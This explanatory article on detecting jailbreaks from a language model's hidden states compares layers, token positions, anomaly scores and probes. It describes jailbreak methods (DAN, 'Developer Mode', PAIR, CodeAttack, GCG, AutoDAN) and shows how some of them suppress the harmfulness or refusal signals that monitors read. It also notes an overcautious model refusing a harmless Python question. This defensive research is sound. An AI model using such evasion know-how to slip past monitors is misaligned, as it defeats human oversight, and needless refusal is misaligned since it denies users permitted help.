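# Which layer and token position of a language model best reveal jailbreak attempts

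## What a hidden-state detector reads

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a harmful request that it has been trained to refuse. The prompt may wrap the request in a story, attach strings of odd characters to it, or argue for it. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text at each stage of processing. One type of defence uses a detector that can check some of these numbers for signs of a jailbreak before the model produces the first word of its reply.

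Even a short prompt yields thousands of these lists, and many detectors use only one. The choice matters because of how information moves from one list to another.

### From text to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Qwen's *Key Concepts* distinguishes these regular tokens from control tokens, which represent a function rather than human language. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each vector holds 4,096 numbers.

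At this point the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show the trouble with a chicken that didn't cross the road because it was too tired, and another that didn't cross because it was too wide. "It" means the chicken in one sentence and the road in the other. The model builds in this context over a series of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B). Each layer makes two additions to each token's vector. An attention step adds a mixture of information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then adds the result of a further computation on that token alone. Leaving out some rescaling:

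h(ℓ+1, i) = h(ℓ, i) + attention output + feedforward output

Here ℓ is the layer, i is the token's position in the prompt, and h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state, the model's vector for that token at that layer. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so a hidden state is a running total of the layers' contributions so far.

In its simplest form, the attention output for token i is a weighted sum:

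a(i) = Σ α(i, j) · x(j), over all j ≤ i

The x(j) are the tokens' current vectors. The weights α(i, j) add up to one, and each weight is larger the more similar x(i) and x(j) are. (Real models first pass the vectors through learned matrices and run many such sums in parallel.) The condition j ≤ i matters for detection because it means token i draws only on itself and earlier tokens, which is called causal attention. The two chicken sentences are identical through the word "it", so the hidden states of "it" are the same in both at every layer, and only the hidden states of later tokens can reflect which meaning was right.

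### The template around the message

Before a chat model receives the user's text, software places it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens and role names that marks who is speaking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes a template derived from ChatML, an early OpenAI format. In it, five tokens follow the last word of the user's message: a marker that ends the message, a line break, a marker that starts a new message, the word "assistant", and another line break. The model's reply comes right after these tokens.

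Meta's *Llama 3.1* documents a format with an end-of-turn marker, a header-opening marker, the word "assistant", a header-closing marker, and a blank line. Meta's *Model cards and prompt formats* notes that the specified line breaks must be present in the tokenizer's input, so they are template tokens like the others.

These tokens are the same in every conversation. Before the first layer, the closing line break has the same vector whether the user asked about a cake or a bomb, so a detector reading it there could only guess. Any later difference between two prompts at that position must come from earlier tokens, through attention in the model's layers.

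### A running example

Consider a jailbreak that consists of a 200-token role-play wrapper with a 20-token harmful request inside it, followed by a harmless instruction about formatting. The ChatML template comes after. Counting from the first token of the user's message:

| Positions | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–140 | Role-play: setting and characters | 140 |
| 141–160 | [harmful request, spoken by a character] | 20 |
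| 161–200 | Role-play continues | 40 |
| 201–210 | "Answer as a numbered list with a short title." | 10 |
| 211–215 | End-of-message marker, line break, start-of-message marker, "assistant", line break | 5 |

The last instruction token, the full stop after "title", is at position 210. The final prompt token, the second line break of the template, is at position 215. Neither belongs to the harmful request, which ended 50 tokens before the full stop. In many test sets, by contrast, the harmful request is the whole message, so its last word is at or near the last instruction token.

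Because attention is causal, the states at positions 1 to 140 contain no information about the request. Every state from position 161 onward can contain some, if attention has carried it forward. The amount varies by position and can only be determined by experiment. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the harmfulness of a request encoded at the last instruction token and the coming refusal at the final prompt token. With 32 layers and 215 positions, the example gives a detector 6,880 hidden states to choose from, or about 28 million numbers.

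### Measuring distance from ordinary prompts

Some detectors need no examples of attacks. They collect the hidden states of ordinary prompts at a chosen layer and position, then give a new prompt an anomaly score based on how far its state z lies from that collection.

Straight-line distance is a poor measure, since hidden states vary widely along some directions and barely at all along others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the mean of the ordinary states and C their covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write the distance as

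MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is a squared distance, and some detectors take its square root. The diagonal variant keeps each coordinate's own standard deviation σ and ignores how coordinates vary together:

s(z) = √ Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)², over all coordinates i

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies the diagonal form at the last token to the change from one layer to the next, h(ℓ+1, i) − h(ℓ, i), rather than to the state itself.

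A small case shows the difference. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), standard deviations 3 and 1, and a correlation of 0.8. C then has the rows (9, 2.4) and (2.4, 1). Three new prompts land equally far from the mean by a ruler:

| Prompt | Straight-line distance | Diagonal | Full Mahalanobis (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (6, 2) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Q = (6, −2) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
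| R = (2, 6) | 6.3 | 6.0 | 9.1 |

For P, the full formula gives (36 − 57.6 + 36) / 3.24 = 4.4, with a square root of 2.1. For Q, the middle term changes sign, so the result is (36 + 57.6 + 36) / 3.24 = 40, with a square root of 6.3. Q has the larger distance because it breaks the pattern among ordinary prompts, where the two coordinates tend to rise together, as they do in P. Only the full distance reflects this difference. R is six standard deviations out on the second coordinate, so the diagonal version is enough to detect it.

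Ren and colleagues' own proposal, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

MD₀ is the distance computed from a fit to a broader background collection. In the small case, if the background had standard deviations of 6 and 2 and no correlation, MD₀ would be 2 for both P and Q, and their relative scores would be 2.4 and 38.

Subtracting the background distance helps mainly in high dimensions. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and an attack shifts one of them by five standard deviations. For ordinary prompts, the squared distance from the mean averages 4,096 and varies by about 90 from prompt to prompt. The attack adds only 25. A detector that measured only the shifted coordinate would catch nearly every such attack, but the full sum ranks an attack above an ordinary prompt only about 58% of the time. Ren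 and colleagues observed the same problem in an image classifier. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed along the 120 directions of greatest variance, while the remaining directions contributed similar amounts for both. Subtracting the background distance cancelled much of that shared contribution and raised the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image above a familiar one from 75% to 81%.

Their method assumes that the ordinary examples are sorted into classes. It fits each class separately and uses the smallest relative distance as the score. If all the ordinary prompts form a single class, the class fit and the background fit are identical, so every score is zero. A jailbreak detector therefore needs either several classes of ordinary prompts or a separate, wider background set.

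A nearest-neighbour score compares a new vector with individual ordinary examples, without computing means or covariances. The common version, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies to image features, scales every vector to length one and takes the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest ordinary example. Suppose three ordinary prompts have the scaled states (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and a new prompt's state (0, 5) scales to (0, 1). Its distances to them are 1.41, 0.89 and 0.63, so with k = 2 the score is 0.89. A state of (0, 50) would score the same, since scaling discards length.

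### Two hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions

The full Mahalanobis distance is hard to estimate in practice because it requires a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates. Min and colleagues calibrate on 200 clean prompts, a realistic number for someone setting up a monitor, but 200 prompts provide only about 0.8 million numbers from which to estimate those entries.

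The shortage is worse than that ratio suggests. After subtracting their mean, 200 points can vary along at most 199 directions, so the measured variance in the other 3,897 is exactly zero. Because the formula divides by variance, it gives an infinite distance for any new prompt that differs from the mean along one of those directions. Practically every prompt will, whether or not it is an attack.

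Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, address this failure and the milder one in which the matrix is invertible but inverting it magnifies every estimation error. Their remedy, shrinkage, blends the measured matrix with a very plain one:

C* = (1 − δ) · C + δ · m · I

Here m is the average variance across all coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method estimates from the data. Shrinkage lowers large variances, raises small ones, and replaces zeros with δ · m, which avoids division by zero. But it can't recover the true variances of the 3,897 unobserved directions. It assigns them all the same variance, so if an attack differs from ordinary prompts in one of these directions where real prompts hardly vary, the score will understate how unusual the attack is.

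Detector designers therefore tend to reduce the number of dimensions first. Min and colleagues estimate 4,096 separate standard deviations per layer, for which 200 prompts are enough. They apply shrinkage only in a later step, which combines one score per layer, or at most 48 scores. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) projects each hidden state onto the directions in which its training prompts vary most, up to 32 of them, then fits a Ledoit–Wolf covariance with at most 528 distinct entries.

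The two designs rest on opposite assumptions about where attacks show up. Min and colleagues hold that the most revealing deviations are in coordinates that hardly vary among clean prompts, which a projection onto the directions of greatest variance could discard. Ren and colleagues' results on images favour the high-variance directions. But Min and colleagues measure changes between layers, and Ren and colleagues measured image features, so neither result settles which directions best reveal a jailbreak in a language model's hidden states.

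### Probes, and how to grade a detector

A probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of prompts labelled benign or jailbreak. The simplest multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results. Mia, Molto and colleagues (*GUARD-SLM*, 2026) train a more flexible probe, a support vector machine, on the last token's hidden state at one layer. They try several layers and keep the one where the probe classifies best.

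Training a probe on labelled examples finds the few directions that matter among the thousands that don't, so their signal isn't drowned out. But the probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If the jailbreaks in the training set are all long and the benign prompts all short, it can separate them by length alone. An anomaly score isn't trained on attacks, so it can't overfit to them, but it flags anything unusual, including a harmless prompt in a language missing from the calibration set. Min and colleagues compared their anomaly score with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks of each type. LLMScan's average AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama-3-8B but by only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B.

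AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. If three attacks score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless prompts score 6, 5, 3 and 1, the attack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A detector also needs a threshold, which determines its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags. In this example, a threshold of 5.5 catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four harmless prompts. One way to set the threshold is by rank. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* compares each new score with the scores of held-out prompts from a known source, so a prompt farther out than all 199 held-out prompts gets a value of 1/200. The guarantee behind this value holds only while new prompts from that source resemble the held-out ones.

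Even a small false-positive rate matters a great deal in deployment. In tests on backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), Min and colleagues aimed for 10% false positives and got between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate that caught 90% of attacks would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each attack it caught. Such a detector can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would deploy.

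### Content, wording and the coming reply

In Min and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks stood out at earlier layers than backdoors did. Jailbreaks come in several kinds. An optimised suffix, such as one produced by GCG, is a string of tokens that a search algorithm has tuned until the model complies, and it usually looks like gibberish. A role-play jailbreak asks the model to play a character or presents the request as fiction. The best-known role-play family is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A persuasion jailbreak uses ordinary prose to give the model reasons to comply, such as an appeal to authority or a claim of good purpose.

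A detector that flags jailbreak prompts may be responding to the harmful content, the adversarial wording, or whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Varying the prompt can change one of these without changing the others.

| Prompt | Harmful content | Adversarial wording | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20-token request alone | yes | no | refusal |
| The running example, when it works | yes | yes | compliance |
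| The running example, when it fails | yes | yes | refusal |
| The same role-play around a cake recipe | no | yes | compliance |
| "How do I kill a Python process?", put to an overcautious model | no | no | refusal |

A detector that responds to adversarial wording would flag the cake recipe. A detector that responds to upcoming refusals would flag the Python question and miss the working jailbreak. Harm and refusal are also separate inside the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the direction separating harmful from harmless instructions was nearly perpendicular to the direction of refusal (cosine 0.16, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction).

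Test sets often mix these cases because prompts are labelled as attacks whether or not they succeed. When Mia and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-2-7B, GCG suffixes succeeded 0.19% of the time and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 98.65% of the time. A detector that predicts refusals could therefore do very well on the GCG prompts and fail on the AutoDAN ones. Mia and colleagues also report that optimised jailbreaks sit farther from benign prompts than plain harmful requests do, which would let a detector score well on wording alone. However, they judged this from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions and do not preserve distances between clusters.

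Min and colleagues tested this more directly by running their detector on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak wrapper. On Llama-3-8B it flagged 27% of these, against at least 92% of DAN prompts, so on that model it was mostly detecting the wrapper. On Qwen2.5-14B it flagged 92% of the bare requests. They conclude that the larger model distinguishes harmful content even without adversarial wording. That may be true, but an anomaly score rises for any prompt unlike the calibration prompts. To separate harm from unfamiliarity, they would also need to test harmless requests with the same length and phrasing.

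## The last word of the request and the template tokens after it

A detector that uses only one hidden state usually takes it from near the end of the prompt, because causal attention gives the tokens there access to everything before them. The last instruction token and the final prompt token both have access to the whole request, which is a reason to expect their hidden states to carry the same information.

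Zhao and colleagues left the template tokens off the end of harmful prompts and found that chat models refused far fewer of them. In Llama 2, those tokens are only a closing marker, which the tokenizer splits into a few pieces.

### Four groups of prompts

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a hidden state that separates harmful from harmless requests in an ordinary test set could reflect either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. All their prompts were plain instructions with no jailbreak wrapper.

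The well-behaved cases gave them two reference clusters, one of refused harmful instructions and one of accepted harmless instructions. They then checked which cluster each exception fell closer to. Using cosine similarity, with c₁ as the centre of the refused harmful cluster and c₂ as the centre of the accepted harmless one, the score of a hidden state h is

s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

A positive score means that h lies closer to the refused harmful instructions.

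| Exception | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The exceptions joined the cluster that matched their content at the last instruction token, but the one that matched the model's behaviour at the final prompt token.

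Zhao and colleagues also scored every template token and the tokens just before the template, averaging over the middle layers. A position counted as encoding harmfulness only if accepted harmful instructions scored high there and refused harmless ones scored low. The last instruction token was the only position that met both conditions in every model they tested. A detector that reads one token too late can therefore fail to separate instructions cleanly by whether their content is harmful.

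The researchers point out that the clusters alone leave another explanation open. A model might answer a harmful request because it misclassifies it as harmless, in which case the final prompt token could still encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. Ruling this out requires changing the hidden states and observing what the model does.

### Steering, then asking about harm

The difference between the two cluster centres at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and the same kind of difference at the final prompt token gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

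Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the hidden states as the model runs:

h′ = h + α · v

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. Zhao and colleagues found that steering harmless instructions along either direction made models refuse them. So refusal alone can't show that the two directions represent different things.

To solve this, they put the request inside a longer prompt that asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this prompt, "No" resembles a refusal but means that the request is safe. When the request was to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not.

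The cake example is weak evidence, because an unchanged "No" could mean that refusal steering had no effect at all. A second example in Zhao and colleagues' slides is stronger evidence. The model normally answers "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb, but steering along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", meaning that the request is harmless. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding more of it should have left "Certainly" in place.

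One reader objected that "No" is not a refusal because it answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. On this reading, the result might even show the refusal direction failing to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that they identify refusals by matching the output against typical refusal wording, and that the refusal rate in this task is the rate of "No". They described the direction's name as mainly functional and suggested that the direction promotes refusal words in a fairly shallow way. If the model were not limited to two fixed answers, they expected it to sometimes decline and sometimes reply with something like "No".

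Given this exchange, the signal that a detector reads at the final prompt token is closer to whether the reply will open with refusal words than to whether the model has decided that the request is wrong. A jailbreak that changes only how the reply opens could remove that signal and leave the harmfulness signal unchanged.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts at the last word of the request and at the template tokens after it. The refusal scores fell below zero overall, but the harmfulness scores of some jailbreaks stayed high. Their detector, Latent Guard, therefore uses the harmfulness signal instead of the refusal signal, and classifies a prompt by which cluster its hidden state falls into.

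They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. The tests covered jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, along with the two kinds of exception from the clustering experiment. Across the jailbreak methods, Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. Its clearest advantages were on persuasion and on harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

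Persuasion prompts are a good test of whether a detector responds to content, because they contain no odd characters to detect. Latent Guard missed a quarter of them on Qwen2, and its catch rate doesn't show how many everyday prompts it would flag.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed, so an operator could keep using a detector based on that signal even if someone had trained the refusals away. But the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a detector built from examples of one kind of harm may be weaker on other kinds.

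### Anomaly scores at the template tokens

Latent Guard uses labelled examples, whereas an anomaly score is built from ordinary prompts alone, nearly all of which the model answers. At the final prompt token, the states for ordinary prompts therefore mostly come from cases where the model is about to answer. The model is also about to answer a successful jailbreak, so the jailbreak looks ordinary in that respect.

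Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a designer projects the hidden states onto 32 uncorrelated directions, each scaled to a standard deviation of one. The squared distance of an ordinary prompt then averages 32 and varies by about 8. Suppose also that refusal shifts a state by eight standard deviations along one direction at the final prompt token, and that harmful content shifts it by six along one direction at the last instruction token. The average scores are:

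| Prompt | Last instruction token | Final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 32 | 32 |
| Harmful request, refused | 32 + 36 = 68 | 32 + 64 = 96 |
| Successful jailbreak | 32 + 36 = 68 | 32 |

The final prompt token gives the better separation for refused requests but no separation for the jailbreak that works. A test set made up mostly of failed attacks would still make this position look better.

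The score also depends on the choice of calibration prompts. If the model refused one in twenty of them, the measured standard deviation along the refusal direction would be about 2 instead of 1, and a refusal would add about 14 to the score instead of 64.

The table also leaves out the wrapper text that real jailbreaks add to a harmful request. Unusual wording can make a prompt stand out at the template tokens even when the model is about to comply. On Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues' last-token detector flagged DAN prompts far more often than bare harmful requests. A safety-trained model should refuse most such bare requests, so the wrapper apparently affected the detector's score much more than a coming refusal did. The detector's diagonal distance sums over thousands of coordinates, which may have obscured the refusal signal.

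In the running example, the two positions are 210, the full stop after "title", and 215, the template's last line break. Right after 215, the model starts a numbered list if the role-play works, as it would for many harmless prompts, or a refusal if the role-play fails. The same prompt can work on one model and fail on another. A detector that relied on the refusal signal at 215 would therefore catch the attack only on a model that was going to refuse it anyway. A detector of harmfulness at 210 could catch it on both models if the signal from the request was still present there, 50 tokens after the request ended.

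The formatting sentence before the template could also matter. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) found that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests made models of various types and sizes refuse less often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the directions related to refusal, harm and instructions shared some information but were partly distinct. "Answer as a numbered list with a short title" is a neutral instruction, so it could weaken the refusal signal at 215 without adding anything suspicious to the prompt.

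### Why the refusal decision collects there

One reason is that the model computes the first word of its reply from the last layer's hidden state at the final prompt token. If one prompt leads to "Sorry" and another to "Sure", their hidden states must differ at that position by the last layer.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), an early study of these positions, averaged the hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions at the last token and subtracted one mean from the other. Removing the resulting direction from the model prevented refusals, and adding it caused them. Later work often used similarity to this direction as a measure of harmfulness, a practice that Zhao and colleagues' experiment called into question.

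The final token carries the decision because the model must choose the reply's first word there, but the other template tokens don't produce any words of the reply. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what those tokens contribute in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, then compared the final token's attention to earlier tokens. With harmful instructions, some attention heads (the weighted sums that an attention step computes in parallel) shifted weight from the instruction to the template. In one head of Llama-3-8B, the weight was on the word "tea" when the instruction was harmless and on the template's word "assistant" when it was harmful.

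Attention weights show where information could come from, but not whether it affects the outcome. To test whether it does, Leong and colleagues ran the harmful prompt but replaced some of its value vectors, which attention adds up, with those from the paired harmless prompt. They replaced the vectors for either the instruction tokens or the template tokens, but never for the final token. A probe on the final token's last-layer state then estimated whether the model would comply.

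Replacing the template's vectors in a few important heads moved the model strongly towards compliance. Replacing the instruction's vectors had much less effect in most models, even across many heads. The template tokens before the final token already contain the relevant information about the request, and the final token gets that information mostly from them.

This dependence is also a weakness. Leong and colleagues left the harmful instructions unchanged but kept the template replacements in place while the models wrote their replies. The models complied with harmful requests about as often as they did under specialised jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. The two Llama-3 models were among the vulnerable models, although they resisted some ordinary attacks well.

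Ordinary jailbreaks can't replace vectors, but they can disrupt the information gathered at the template tokens. In Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe for every layer and template position and measured the share of attack prompts each probe classified as harmful. Successful attacks lowered this share at every template position. For failed attacks, at the positions from "assistant" to the closing blank line, the share was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near that of plain harmful requests. Moving a detector to another template token would therefore not have caught the successful attacks.

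Although these are called harmfulness probes, they were trained on harmful and harmless prompts at the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states track whether the model will refuse. The probes may have detected the coming refusal instead of harmfulness, which would explain why they scored successful attacks low.

### From the request to the template, layer by layer

If the template tokens summarise the request, the causes of a jailbreak's success should be in the request tokens in early layers and in the template tokens in later layers. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents a method, LOCA, that can check this. LOCA takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, then searches for the smallest set of changes to the jailbreak's hidden states that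 makes the model refuse again.

Each change affects one token along one direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many components that people can try to interpret. For token i and direction v, LOCA estimates the effect of a change as

d(i, v) = (∇KL · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

KL measures how much the model's predictions for the first word of its reply differ between the two prompts, and ∇KL is the rate at which that difference changes with the token's hidden state. The second factor is how far the state would have to move along v to match the refused request. LOCA makes the change with the most negative d, since that should reduce the difference most, then recalculates and repeats. On Llama-3.1-8B, this restored refusal after about six changes on average.

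The chosen tokens depended on depth:

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Relative depth | Tokens that LOCA chose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | mostly instruction tokens |
| 7 | 0.22 | no strong preference |
| 15 | 0.47 | mostly template tokens, with some instruction tokens |

At layer 15, nearly all the chosen tokens were punctuation, which Kumar and Ahuja define to include every template token. Some were punctuation marks inside the user's message, so the relevant information also collects outside the template. Gemma-2-2B gave similar results.

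One successful attack on Llama told the model to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. At layer 11, two changes were enough to restore the refusal. One strengthened a component associated with harmful requests at the template's "assistant" token. The other weakened a component associated with harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the message. Restoring the refusal at layer 3 took five changes, which were harder to interpret.

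These results show where a small change would alter the reply, which may not be where a detector can best tell attacks from harmless prompts. LOCA also compares each jailbreak with the refused request it came from, which a deployed detector doesn't have. Still, the results are a reason not to read template tokens in the earliest layers, where the request's own tokens matter more.

### Conversations with several turns

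All of these experiments used single prompts. In a multi-turn attack, the user works towards a harmful goal over several messages, each of which may look fairly innocent. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three such attack methods (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) against Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Researchers computed harmfulness directions at the last token of the attacker's message by contrasting harmful with benign conversations. They computed a second set of directions at the end-of-turn marker that follows, contrasting successful with failed attacks as a proxy for refusal. The harmfulness directions gave higher AUROC in most settings, and the two kinds of direction were only weakly aligned. Harmfulness became easier to detect in later turns. Removing the earlier turns, or packing the whole conversation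 into one message, generally made it harder to detect.

The results fit Zhao and colleagues' account but don't test it cleanly. The token position and the contrast changed together, so the lower AUROC at the end-of-turn marker may only mean that successful and failed attacks are harder to tell apart than harmful and benign conversations. The marker is also the first template token, while Zhao and colleagues found refusal at the final prompt token. The paper's abstract places the growing separation at the end-of-turn marker, but its methods section defines every harmfulness direction at the token before that marker. A direct test would compute both contrasts at both positions.

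The prompt should include the conversation's history when a detector reads the last instruction token. Husieva and Alvarez also found that directions learned from one attack method worked less well on others, and that X-Teaming was the weakest match.

### Jailbreaks that suppress the harmfulness signal

Latent Guard depends on jailbreaks leaving the harmfulness signal in place. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested this with three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Besides DAN, these were PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request until it succeeds, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a code-completion task. At layer 27 of 32, they measured harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at a template token after it:

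| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | present | present |
| DAN | present | suppressed |
| PAIR | suppressed | present |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed |
| Benign request | absent | absent |

DAN behaves as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts, so a harmfulness detector at the last instruction token could catch it. The same detector would miss PAIR, because PAIR's rewriting made the request look harmless. Reading both the last instruction token and the template tokens after it would catch DAN and PAIR, but CodeAttack was close to the benign prompts on both measures.

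PAIR doesn't fit the simple account of the template tokens, because its attacks succeeded even though the refusal signal was present. Leong and colleagues, using the slightly older Llama-3-8B, had found that successful attacks lowered the corresponding signal at every template position. The two studies used different prompts to define their directions, and Chua and colleagues' table entries come from one late layer, so the results may conflict because of how the signal was measured. Either way, a strong refusal signal at a template token doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

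Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. The two directions largely coincide near layer 12, so reading both positions there may add little over reading just one.

A signal of harm that is missing from the prompt's states can appear once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues measured both signals again during the reply, at the token where they peaked for each kind of prompt. At those tokens, DAN and PAIR grouped with ordinary harmful replies, while CodeAttack showed a weaker signal. Leong and colleagues used a similar effect as a defence, applying their template probes to the reply and steering towards refusal when a probe detected harm. This cut PAIR's success rate on Gemma-2-9B from 94.3% to 11.9%. A detector that must decide before the reply starts can't use this evidence.

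Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that harmful prompts would activate both directions together. This cut PAIR's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. CodeAttack prompts produced hidden states with almost no component along either direction, so the training had little to strengthen. Chua and colleagues propose adding such attacks to the examples that define the directions, but have not yet tested whether that would make CodeAttack detectable at either position.

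## Harmful requests that the final token no longer shows

CodeAttack prompts showed almost no sign of harm at the last instruction token or in the template. Reading only these positions doesn't show whether the hidden states of earlier tokens also lacked that sign. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) took the jailbreaks that a final-token detector had missed and ran the same detector on their earlier tokens.

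### Probes trained on plain requests

The detector comes from *SafeSwitch*, a defence that switches a model to a more cautious output layer when its probes predict a harmful reply. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained the first probe to recognise harmful requests from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Their harmful examples came from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests in 45 categories. To keep the probe from learning writing style, they had GPT-4o turn each request into a harmless one with the same sentence structure. For example, GPT-4o turned a request about poisoning a neighbour's dog into one about desserts for a party. They also added harmless questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

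Doda used the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained matching ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The released probe reads the last layer, according to HakHan's *SafeSwitch / README.md*. Doda doesn't name a layer for the other two but says they have the same interface. Doda also doesn't say whether template tokens follow the user's text. They probably do, because a later part of the experiment is restricted to the user's own tokens, which would be pointless without a template. If so, the probe would read position 215 in the running example.

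Doda made 900 jailbreak prompts by taking SORRY-Bench requests held out from training and putting them into wrappers from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of questions that sound risky but are safe to answer.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in wrappers | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
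| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Detection fell because of the wrappers, not because the requests were unfamiliar. The probes flagged at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, neither of which was in the training data.

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* found the last token's final hidden state to be enough for robust detection of unsafe prompts, and Doda's high scores on plain requests agree with that finding. The scores also suggest that, with labelled training, a probe can find signs of harm at this token even when the model is about to comply, as long as the request has no wrapper. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the SafeSwitch paper, reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 58% of SORRY-Bench requests. A probe that detected only coming refusals would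 miss most requests like these, yet Doda's probe flagged 95% of similar ones.

Doda's probes flag a prompt when their score passes 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flag between 23% and 36% of the XSTest prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a more extreme case on Llama, where a threshold low enough to catch about 95% of a set of harmful requests also blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on sensitive topics.

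### Why a wider probe did not help

The probe first multiplies the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, by a matrix with 64 rows, producing 64 numbers. Two prompts get the same score if their hidden states differ only in directions orthogonal to all 64 rows.

To test whether 64 directions are too few, Doda trained probes with up to 1,024. On Llama, detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0%. On Mistral it varied between 83% and 92% with no clear trend, and on OLMo3 it fell from 63.6% to 55.7%.

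Doda then measured how much of a given direction d the original probe could use:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Πd is the part of d within the probe's 64 directions, and ‖d‖² is the squared length of d. Suppose a hidden state had two coordinates and a probe read only the first. For a difference of (1, 3), the squared length is 1 + 9 = 10, of which the visible part contributes 1, so the visible share is 10%.

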